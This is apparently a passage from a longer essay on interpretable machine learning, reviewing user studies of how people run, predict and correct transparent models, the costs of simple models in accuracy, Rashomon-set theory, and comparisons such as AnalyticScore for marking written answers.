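Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network to run. The inputs had names like a and b, so nobody could guess an answer from outside knowledge. Participants followed a flow chart for the tree. For the regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its weight, adding the results and converting the total to a probability. The network needed a similar worksheet for each node. Each model's answer was yes or no.

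The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked what the model would predict now. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. The correct prediction changed in half of these "what if" questions, so someone who always repeated the original prediction would have scored 50 per cent. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried.

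| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the model correctly | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Answered "what if" correctly | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Got both right | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so these figures overstate how many participants worked out the answer. If everyone either worked it out or guessed, about 54 per cent worked it out for the tree, 27 per cent for the regression and 20 per cent for the network. This correction is crude, because a mistake in a long calculation often leaves the yes-or-no answer unchanged. For "what if" questions about the network, the results were no better than guessing.

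The poor results for weighted sums come from a regression worksheet that was much harder to use than a scoring card. One version began with −218 × 0.2 and −220 × −0.09. It ended with a formula that participants could paste into a search engine, which was unnecessary because the probability is above 50 per cent exactly when the total is above zero. A card with small whole numbers and a threshold avoids both the difficult multiplication and the formula. Slack and colleagues did not test one, so their 64 per cent is probably a pessimistic estimate for the Marburg score.

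To measure how much work a prediction takes, they counted the operations a computer performs to make it. Each question in a tree costs three: fetching the value, checking whether the path ends there, and comparing the value with the cut-off. Reaching the end costs two more. A path with d questions therefore takes

3d + 2

operations, or 17 for five questions and 32 for ten. More operations meant more time, and some participants spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for the trees, but it showed no clear trend for the regressions or the networks. The counts for those two models covered a narrow range and didn't overlap, so the experiment can't show whether people failed at networks because they were networks or because they were long. With the largest ones, at more than 100 operations, participants consistently failed.

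Slack and colleagues also cite six earlier studies by Lage and colleagues, in which 900 people worked with sets of rules. People again took longer with more complicated rules, but they were not significantly less accurate. Extra steps reliably slow people down, but whether they also make them less accurate may depend on how much time people are willing to spend.

### Shortcuts

People who have a model's full calculation in front of them don't always carry it out. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The students had either a decision tree or a set of weights that approximated the network. Students using the tree traced the path from the top. Some using the weights multiplied and added, but skipped contributions that looked small and rounded the rest. Others did no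 arithmetic and just noted which weights were positive and which measurements were high. One student found the exact sums too complicated and had trouble whenever the total was close to zero. These shortcuts can change the answer when the total is near the threshold, but do little harm in clear cases.

The researchers then tested 340 people online, hiding the explanation on some trials. When participants could see the tree, they predicted the network's answer correctly 79 per cent of the time for mushrooms and 75 per cent for wine. From memory, they scored 64 per cent for both. Weights were easier to remember, and hiding them made no significant difference. But on the mushrooms, people scored only 66 per cent with the weights visible, worse than with the tree visible, perhaps because the mushroom data fit a simple sum less well. Following the explanation perfectly would have scored only 90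 per cent, because the researchers chose cases in which the explanation and the network disagreed one time in ten. They also excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test, so the results describe roughly the more capable half of those who took it.

A second task was to change one measurement so that the network's answer flipped. For wine, people succeeded 44 per cent of the time with weights and 27 per cent with the tree. Some repeated their previous change even when it didn't suit the new case. But participants were probably not at fault for many of the failures, because the network's real cut-offs differed from those in the tree. A participant could move the alcohol content just past the tree's threshold and still fail, although the same change would have succeeded if the tree had been the model. The low score is therefore stronger evidence against explaining a black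 box with a tree than against using a tree as the model.

People can predict a model's output without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify line graphs on which a coloured band marked the section that supposedly determined the classification. They had 20 practice graphs with the answers and then 20 without. The researchers varied how much the band overlapped with the section the AI used. Participants were less accurate at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100, while the comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even at 100 per cent overlap, only some participants did much better than chance, and some accurate ones described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using.

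The gap between predicting and understanding should be smaller for a scoring card than for a coloured band, because the rule is written on the card, while readers have to infer it from the band. In the experiment, participants' own ratings matched their accuracy only when the explanations were completely correct. Baer and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory, but it is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people whether they found an explanation clear.

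### One bedroom and three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of whether people catch a model's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 Americans recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the predictions were the same in every group except for one unusual apartment described below, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

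With two features, the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. A fifth group worked without a model.

The first ten new apartments were ordinary. The eleventh had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model put it at $1.19 million, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the twelfth, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Anyone who could see the weights could do the sum:

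3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gives a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms an absurd price, even though the sum is correct. Few buyers would pay another $350,000 for the third bathroom.

People who saw the two weights were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions. The test statistics imply a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between participants' average errors. But they didn't make better use of the model. On the ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to its predictions than those of people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model (a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the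 participants.

Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the model's inflated estimate for the apartment with three bathrooms. Their own estimates stayed closer to it by about 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. That is roughly $37,000 if the paper's variance tables are in millions of dollars, which seems likely from the size of the values. The results for the apartment with two bathrooms were less consistent. People without any model estimated that apartment's price better than people with one, although they had done worse on ordinary apartments.

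The second experiment used prices a tenth as high, in case New York's property market had confused people from elsewhere, and the main results were the same. In a later analysis of both experiments, the group that saw all eight weights, and so had the most information, did worst at guessing the model's predictions, at following them and at estimating ordinary prices.

### Why visible weights got in the way

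Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting its prediction for the odd apartment. They may have been too busy with the weights to notice that the apartment was odd. They may also have been affected by anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one already has in mind. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before they gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed well, so they started from a very high number. Those who couldn't see them often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and their lower guess pulled their own estimate in the right direction.

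In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers calculated how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates an apartment's price at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a score of 0.5. Scores were no higher for people who saw the model's two weights than for people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. Calling that black box a "human expert" made no significant difference. But seeing the weights no longer did harm, possibly because people had already looked carefully at each apartment.

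The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a red message beside the odd apartments, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. The table gives the effect of visible weights on the estimate for the three-bathroom apartment, calculated from the published tests.

| Experiment | Participants | How much less people corrected the model if they saw its weights (standard deviations) |
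|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices cut to a tenth | 750 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Under 0.05, not significant |
| 4. No message | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Message about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 |

The message improved estimates by about a third of a standard deviation overall. Results were similar for a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, though a small difference remained even with the message, which could be due to chance.

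Anchoring on a guess can't explain the fourth experiment, because participants didn't make one. The researchers' remaining explanation is overload, but two weights and a constant are not much information. People may instead have found the weights persuasive. "Each bathroom is worth $350,000" sounds like a reason, and reading it may lead someone to accept a price they would otherwise have questioned. The red message would counteract this too, since it told people to allow for the layout. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a warning helps than that overload caused the problem.

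These results cover only mistakes in the rule itself. The inputs and arithmetic were all correct, so a participant who rechecked each step would have found nothing wrong. Interchangeable steps help when one step gives a wrong result, because a person can replace that result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not introduce such errors or give participants a step to redo. A fair test of AnalyticScore would be to mislabel some answers and count how many of these errors teachers find with and without the list of labels.

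The researchers had seen from the visible weights that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they looked for apartments that would expose this, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The visible weights therefore helped specialists who were trying to make the model fail, although they hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee.

The researchers advise designers to flag unusual cases, ask people for their own judgement first, and perhaps hide the model's workings until someone wants to see them. A pilot study gives another reason to ask first. People who had seen the model's two weights started to price new apartments as the model did, before they saw its prediction. Likewise, the card a doctor has used for years may influence the doctor's own judgement. But all four experiments used one model, one task and members of the public, and the researchers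 say professionals or other kinds of model might give different results.

### Typing errors and hard questions

A person can also put the wrong facts into a good model. Rudin notes that typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms, and that some have decided whether a defendant got bail. Suppose a clerk gets each entry wrong with probability p, and that a mistake in one entry makes a mistake in the next no more or less likely. The chance of at least one error on a form with n entries is then

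1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rudin supposes that each entry on a form has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent, on a form with 130 entries, and about 5 per cent on a form with five. She calls this a kind of procedural unfairness, because two identical defendants can get different decisions by accident.

The 1 per cent error rate and the independence of errors are both assumptions. Real mistakes tend to cluster, as when a tired clerk reads from the wrong line. If one clerk in ten gets 10 per cent of entries wrong and the others get none wrong, the average rate is still 1 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of the long forms contain an error, and those contain 13 on average.

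Counting all 130 entries also overstates the risk that a mistake will affect the score. The COMPAS score for violent crime uses at most 26 inputs, and a mistake in any other answer does not change it.

| Form | Chance that each entry is wrong | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 130 entries | 1% | 73% |
| 26 entries | 1% | 23% |
| 5 entries | 1% | 5% |
| 5 entries | 5% | 23% |
| 5 entries | 10% | 41% |

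A short form is therefore safer only if its questions are about as easy to answer as the long form's. Deciding whether pressing on a patient's chest reproduces his pain takes more skill than copying a date of birth. Even the highly educated readers who checked AnalyticScore's labels often disagreed. If each of five judgements is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the short form is no more reliable than 26 entries typed at Rudin's error rate, and at 10 per cent it is clearly worse.

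Each answer also counts for more on a short form. One wrong answer changes the Marburg total by a full point, which is enough to change the recommendation for anyone next to the threshold. But a colleague can recheck five answers in a couple of minutes, and hardly anyone will recheck 130. Someone can prove a typing error by comparing the form with the record, but there may be nothing to compare when the error is a doubtful judgement.

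### What people do when they can overrule a model

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing a model's workings makes people more willing to rely on it. In the study, 280 people predicted how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. They could use a model whose predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. The model added up separate contributions from six features, such as temperature and time of day, and half the groups saw a graph of each contribution. Some participants had to use the model's prediction unchanged or not at all, some could change it by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change it freely.

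People who could make small changes were more willing to use the model than people who could only accept or reject it as it was. Seeing the graphs had no significant effect on this choice. Participants who saw them made slightly smaller errors, but this difference wasn't significant either. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that a sense of control may matter more than seeing how a model works.

They also report that 68 participants beat the model, 67 of whom had access to its predictions. They take this as a sign that people can find and fix a model's shortcomings. Luck is another explanation, because someone who starts from good predictions and makes small random changes to 20 of them will sometimes do better than the model. Participants could change only the final number. They could not correct the contribution of the weather, for example, and keep the rest of the sum, so the experiment does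 not test whether people can correct a single step.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. Experts and lay people worked with models that predict named concepts, and some could correct the concepts. Participants generally said they understood the output, but their ratings suggested that the corrections may have confused them about how a concept related to the final prediction or what they were supposed to do with it. This confusion can't arise in the experiments where a program makes the corrections.

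Professionals seem to like seeing how a model works. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings rated a transparent assistant 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and a black box 7.4. Three quarters said the transparent assistant had influenced their decisions, compared with 62.5 per cent for the black box. These percentages would fit six and five people out of eight, so one person's answer may account for the difference. When asked for examples, people were mostly vague about the black box, but one user of the transparent assistant described leg movements that they had missed and the assistant had found.

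### Transparent to whom

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient. Their starting point is that calling a model interpretable presupposes someone who can interpret it. They adopt a formula from earlier work:

explainability = reasoning (transparency | context)

A person has to reason about what a transparent model shows, and the result depends on the setting and on what she already knows. Transparency is necessary because reasoning won't help if the features are unintelligible. But a person can see every part of a model and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

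In a study by Bell and colleagues, people who looked at a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, but it may not be. For example, a tree might first split patients by whether they are over 50, then split both groups by whether they smoke, and predict disease for all smokers and nobody else. Age would then make no difference to any prediction. A nurse could follow this tree perfectly for years and still believe that its predictions depended on age.

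A tree may also be so large that a person needs software to extract the few rules that apply to a case, or the smallest change that would alter the result. This resembles a post-hoc explanation because a separate procedure produces it, but it can be exactly true, since the software takes it directly from the model's structure. Sokol and Vogt argue that this blurs the distinction between models people can understand directly and models that need a separate explanation. It also counts against the strong claim that the steps of a human-executable model are all the explanation anyone needs.

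There is some evidence that people prefer a simplified presentation of a model's rules to the rules themselves. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) describes a user study in which participants saw a patient's estimated risk with either the raw rules behind it or a chart of the contributing factors. They rated the chart as significantly easier to interpret. These ratings don't show that anyone understood the model better, for the same reason as in the line-graph experiment, and the chart leaves out the conditions a person would need to redo the calculation.

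Defenders of human-executable models can accept most of this, because the person making a quick decision isn't the only one who reads a model's steps. Slack and colleagues describe a defence lawyer who wants to check that a client's risk score is correct and to argue about how much a small change in the facts would alter it. She has days instead of seconds, may use a calculator, and can hire a statistician. An auditor is in a similar position, and the researchers who found the bathroom problem by reading the weights were doing an auditor's job. Lawyers and auditors need steps that a competent person can redo and dispute with enough effort. A hurried clerk's failure to notice a problem doesn't show that they would miss it too.

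This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the original claim. The steps were supposed to explain the prediction to anyone who doubts it, and the reply says only that they explain it to people with time and training. A student who can't follow a table of weights then depends on someone who can, and an audit may find a bad rule months after the rule affected decisions. The evidence for the reply is also thin, because none of these experiments gave lawyers, auditors or examiners a disputed case and measured whether visible steps helped them settle it.

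Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model, and that being able to run the model at will is both. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, because the machines have a good track record. Shen's argument is compatible with that of Sokol and Vogt, who are concerned with comprehension, and it gives the auditor another way to find the fault. Without looking at the model's weights, she could enter the same apartment with one, two and three bathrooms and see the predicted price rise by $350,000 each time.

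But she would have to think of varying the bathrooms. Shen concedes that interpretability can work with less data, and that it helps when people can't specify in advance what they want from a model.

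## What these designs cost in accuracy

A model that people can run and correct is still a poor choice if a black box would make far fewer mistakes, as many researchers assume it would. In 2016, a call for proposals on explainable AI from DARPA, the American defence research agency, included a chart in which methods that were easier to explain were less accurate. Rudin calls the chart fictional because it isn't based on data and neither axis has a scale.

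She limits her claim that interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of past arrests. On such data, she writes, neural networks and boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) often do no significantly better than logistic regression or a short rule list, provided that someone has prepared the data well. That preparation can be most of the work. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains with images, where the inputs are pixels, and for them she defends a looser kind of interpretability. One network she describes compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of its training photographs and adds up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the network it came from, but nobody could work out the similarity scores by hand.

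Rudin also thinks published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of new methods. Journals tend to reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to choose favourable datasets and tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Papers that promote simple models deserve the same suspicion.

### Three rules and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from the Broward County records:

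1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

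With λ at 0.01, another rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Rudin reports that the three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on the county's data.

Anyone can also see that the list's prediction for a woman with two earlier offences changes, oddly, from no arrest at age 20 to an arrest at 21, even if she has not offended again.

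The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks. COMPAS is a model designed by experts, not a machine-learning model, and Rudin says it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Its secrecy brought no gain in accuracy in Broward County, but a match between two fairly simple models doesn't show how a simple model compares with a complex one. COMPAS is also easy to equal, since it gave higher risk ratings to many people who were not arrested again. Rudin's better evidence comes from studies that found standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones about equally accurate across several definitions of reoffending and several types of crime. Perhaps nobody can predict arrests well from such records, and every reasonable method soon reaches the same limit.

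### Repairing the data

Rudin came to the subject through a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On any fixed version of these data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Because the analysts could see how a model used each feature, they found errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data were produced. Correcting these and retraining the models improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did. The most accurate models used few features, all of them meaningful.

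A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure the accuracy gained by reading a simpler model and repairing the data. Suppose a black box starts one percentage point ahead, and reading the simpler model leads to data repairs that raise its accuracy by three points. The simpler model is then two points more accurate than the black box was originally. But the black box can be trained on the repaired data too. If it were still more accurate, the most accurate procedure would be to use the simpler model to repair the data and the black box to make the predictions.

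A post-hoc explanation can also reveal bad data, as LIME did when it listed "Posting" among the words a classifier used to identify an atheist newsgroup. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some of the images, and she concedes that an explained black box would have exposed this too. Her account of the grid comes from one project, and no second team repaired the same data using explained black boxes. It is good evidence that readable models help with repairs, but it doesn't show how much more they help than explanations do.

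### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model that comes close to the best one:

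R = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and θ is a tolerance. If the best tree misclassifies 30 per cent of the training cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that misclassifies 31 per cent or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to this set.

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large and varied set of accurate models probably includes a simple one. Size alone can't guarantee this, because the set might consist of countless complicated models that are nearly identical. The argument therefore also rests on an assumption about how closely simple models can imitate complicated ones. Suppose that for every complicated model, some simple one disagrees with it in at most 2 per cent of cases. The simple counterpart of the best model can then make at most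 two percentage points more errors than the best model. If the Rashomon set is large, the imitation can be looser, because the simple model only has to resemble any one of the many accurate models.

Measuring the set directly is difficult, but Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier test, which is to run several standard methods on the data. If the methods perform about equally well on new cases, the set may be large, and the harder search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Semenova and colleagues also examined 52 public datasets, using increasingly deep decision trees or increasingly complicated equations. In all 52, the error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off. After that point, extra complexity mostly added inaccurate models, so the Rashomon ratio fell.

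Why so many datasets should have large Rashomon sets is the subject of a later paper. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace the effect to randomness in the recorded outcomes. Whether someone reoffends may depend on whether he happens to find a job, and clerks sometimes record the wrong outcome. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and chance then reverses 20 per cent of the outcomes. Its error rate rises to

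0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

An error rate of L has a variance of L(1 − L) per case, so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. With more variance, a model's performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to its performance on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2/3n) log(|R|/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) log(|R|/δ) )

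Here n is the number of cases, |R| is the number of models in the set, which is defined by the models' true errors, and σ² is the largest variance among those models. With 1,000 cases, 1,000 models and δ at 0.05, increasing σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points.

An analyst who checks her models on held-out cases will notice the shortfall in accuracy and switch to a simpler class of models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, the standard checking procedure chose shallower decision trees. They also found, on 19 datasets, that a larger share of the models in the simpler class perform nearly as well as the best one, and they proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions. The analyst may then find an even simpler model that is nearly as good.

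### Where the argument gives out

In an invented example, four groups of patients are equally common: those with both of two symptoms, only the first, only the second, or neither. Patients are ill if they have exactly one symptom. A decision tree can classify everyone correctly, but a sum of points with a single threshold can get at most three of the four groups right.

| | Decision tree | Best sum of points | Difference |
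|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| Chance reverses 40% of outcomes | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

With noise, the sum comes within five points of the tree's accuracy, so it enters the Rashomon set if the tolerance is that large. But a coin toss would be right 50% of the time, compared with 55% for the sum and 60% for the tree. The sum therefore still loses half of the achievable improvement over chance, as it did without noise. Near-equal accuracy on a noisy problem can hide a substantial loss. In this case the remedy is to choose another format that a person can carry out, because a nurse could follow the tree as easily as the sum.

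An analyst with more data also has much less reason to choose a simple model over a complicated one. With 100,000 cases instead of 1,000, the 6.8 points in the earlier calculation fall to about 0.6. When the inputs are pixels or raw words, the assumption that a simple model can imitate a complicated one may fail completely, since no short sum over single pixels will behave much like a network that recognises birds.

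Even when an accurate simple model exists, a computer can take impractically long to find it, and there is no mathematical guarantee that its features will mean anything to the person who has to check them.

### Recent comparisons on tables of data

Counterexamples prove little against a claim about what "often" happens. Some are already familiar, such as Lundberg and colleagues' boosted trees, which beat linear models on three medical problems. Measuring the loss of accuracy on many datasets is more useful. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) did this for predictions of quantities. They trained boosted trees, treated every path through every tree as a possible rule, and used an optimisation method to choose a few rules, shorten them and give them new weights. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that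 a model accounts for.

| | Boosted trees | Ten extracted rules | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The full income model contained 500 trees and about 32,000 rules. Across 25 public datasets, models cut to ten rules typically lost about 10 per cent of the original R². Whether that loss matters depends on the decision. For intensive care, a weighted sum of selected features scored only 0.19, so a hospital that tried the two most familiar readable formats would have wrongly concluded that it needed a black box. The result fits the theory well, since an accurate short model existed but took a specialised search to find.

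Liu and colleagues print the intensive care rules as a scorecard of days to add or subtract. One rule adds 1.86 days if the patient has more than 21 different groups of diagnosis codes. The features are meant to come from the first 24 hours, but American hospitals usually assign these codes for billing after discharge, when a long stay has had time to produce more of them. Because the scorecard shows the rule, a reader can question whether the count was available on the first day. If it wasn't, the reported accuracy of both the rules and the trees is too high.

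Simplification can also severely reduce accuracy. Lumadjeng and colleagues started from an equation that multiplies features raised to fitted powers. They dropped the weak features, then either gave the remaining ones equal strength or turned each into a yes/no condition worth a whole number of points. They measured the share of flagged cases that were real defaults or frauds, averaged over every level of strictness. On this measure, flagging at random scores about the same as the share of such cases in the data.

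| Data | Defaults or frauds | Full equation | Fewer features | Fewer features, equal strength | Yes/no scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 10.1% | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 |
| Account fraud | 9.4% | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 |
| Credit default | 22.1% | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 |
| Card fraud | 0.17% | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 |

On the loan data, cutting 42 features to about seven barely reduced accuracy. The large losses came from replacing measurements with yes/no conditions. Much of this was because Lumadjeng and colleagues put every cut-off at the median, so about half of all cases met each condition. The card-fraud model kept three features. If these are independent, about one transaction in eight meets all three conditions. Even if every fraud were among those transactions, only about one in 74 of them would be a fraud. The researchers fixed the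 cut-offs to isolate the effect of yes/no conditions, so the last column doesn't show the best a scorecard can do, but it does show that setting cut-offs by habit can greatly reduce accuracy.

In AgentScore, a language model proposes checklists that use only one-point items. On eight hospital tasks, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues report an average area under the curve of 0.71 for the checklists, 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a decision tree. The checklists beat the tree at predicting two heart conditions but trailed it by 0.06 for kidney injury. The main comparison includes no black box, so it doesn't measure any accuracy that readable models lose relative to one. The Liu comparison uses boosted trees, a method from around 2000, and the loss could be larger against a stronger black box, such as a neural network pretrained on many other tables.

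Because the loss in accuracy ranges from nothing to nearly everything, a general answer is little help to a particular bank or hospital. Rudin once proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A regulator could then see what the black box adds, and the organisation would have to try the alternative. But an organisation that wanted to keep its black box would still have a motive to put little effort into the interpretable model, for example by setting its cut-offs at the median.

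### Marking written answers

Rudin's claim doesn't cover free text. In the 2023 competition for automated marking of mathematics answers, which used material from NAEP, the national survey of what American pupils know, the entries that came close to human accuracy were not interpretable enough for the organisers. But the entrants may have put accuracy first, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy an interpretable entry would have lost.

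Kim and colleagues measured that directly with AnalyticScore on the ten science and reading questions. The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between each system's marks and the human marks. The first row shows the agreement between human scorers.

| | All ten questions | Science | Informational texts | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorers | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained to mark, with the marking guide | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
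| Llama-3.1-8B trained to mark, without the guide | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from Llama-3.1-8B trained to label | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| AnalyticScore, labels from Llama-3.1-8B without that training | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 with marked examples in its prompt | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

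AnalyticScore scores 0.06 lower on average than the best black box. A third of that gap may be due to the marking guide, which the black box had and AnalyticScore did not, rather than to interpretability. Without the guide, the same black box scored 0.76.

The accuracy gap also varies widely between questions. AnalyticScore beat the best black box by 0.06 on one science question and did worse on the other nine questions. On one question about an informational text, it reached only 0.59, compared with 0.77 for the black box and 0.75 for the human scorers. That gap of 0.18 between the two systems is three times the average. The literature column covers only two questions, and both kinds of system did badly on them. The best black box was 0.22 below the human scorers, and AnalyticScore was a further 0.09 below that.

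AnalyticScore's lead over GPT-4.1 is weak evidence about the two designs, because GPT-4.1 received ten marked answers for each possible mark, while AnalyticScore's weights were fitted to most of the training answers. Meta released Llama-3.1 in July 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and much stronger models have followed. A stronger model could improve both the black box and AnalyticScore's labels, so the gap could widen or narrow. The figures also may not hold for other exams. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hardy to support their point that automatic marking of open-ended answers is not yet reliably accurate across different settings.

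The argument that noise closes the accuracy gap is weak here. Human scorers agree well, so a better model could still predict a good deal of the variation in the marks. The gap is 0.08 for informational texts and 0.04 in science. If noise closed it, the gap should be smallest for informational texts, where human scorers agree least.

### Where the loss comes from

A chain of readable steps can lose accuracy in three ways. Nobody may have stated a feature that matters, the labeller may record the stated features wrongly, or the rule that combines them may be too simple. An exam board needs to know which of these is to blame, because each has a different remedy. In principle it could find out by comparing four systems:

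- A, a black box that reads the whole answer;
- B, a black box that gets only the labels for the 15 statements, assigned by people;
- C, a black box that gets only the labels assigned by software;
- D, the sum of points, using the software's labels.

The total loss then splits into parts:

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

The first difference is the loss from unstated features, the second from recording errors, and the third from the simple rule. Kim and colleagues report 0.78 for A and 0.72 for D. Measuring C would require only a computer, but measuring B would require many human labels. At the pace of the seven people who labelled statements for the study, labelling 500 answers to one question would take between 125 and 175 hours, which is a lot for a research group but not for a national exam.

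Without that experiment, the best evidence concerns recording errors. When Kim and colleagues trained the small Llama model to label, AnalyticScore's average rose from 0.58 to 0.71 with the same statements and form of scoring rule. Poor labelling can therefore lower the average by twice the whole remaining gap. An older method called NAM provides similar evidence. It looks for statements using matching phrases and numerical measures of similarity, and it averaged only 0.56 when the researchers gave it AnalyticScore's statements.

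Better labels may not help much with literature, though. GPT-4.1-mini's labels had a QWK of about 0.53 with the human majority and the trained Llama's had about 0.81, yet AnalyticScore marked equally well with either, at 0.60. The comparison of labels used only fifty pairs, a few of which largely determined the QWK, so the difference between the labellers could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the inaccuracy on literature comes mostly from the statements or the sum.

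The statements may explain the lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 wrote them from what students tended to say, without seeing the marking guide, and some of what examiners reward in an answer about a story is hard to put into a short statement. The bird experiments show how much an incomplete list can reduce accuracy. The model that had only the 22 concepts was far less accurate than the hybrid model, which also used unnamed numbers. A test designer could add statements from the marking guide without giving up readability, but using thirty statements instead of fifteen would double the time a teacher needs to check a disputed mark.

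The sum may lower accuracy mainly on the question about a character trait and its evidence, because it can't require the two to match. AnalyticScore scored 0.61 on that question, and the best black box scored 0.72. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with a chain of language-model steps, each of which does one piece of reasoning and produces an output that a person can read. The chain could require the trait and evidence to match, but a teacher would have to check the judgement made at each step, whereas now she only has to add.
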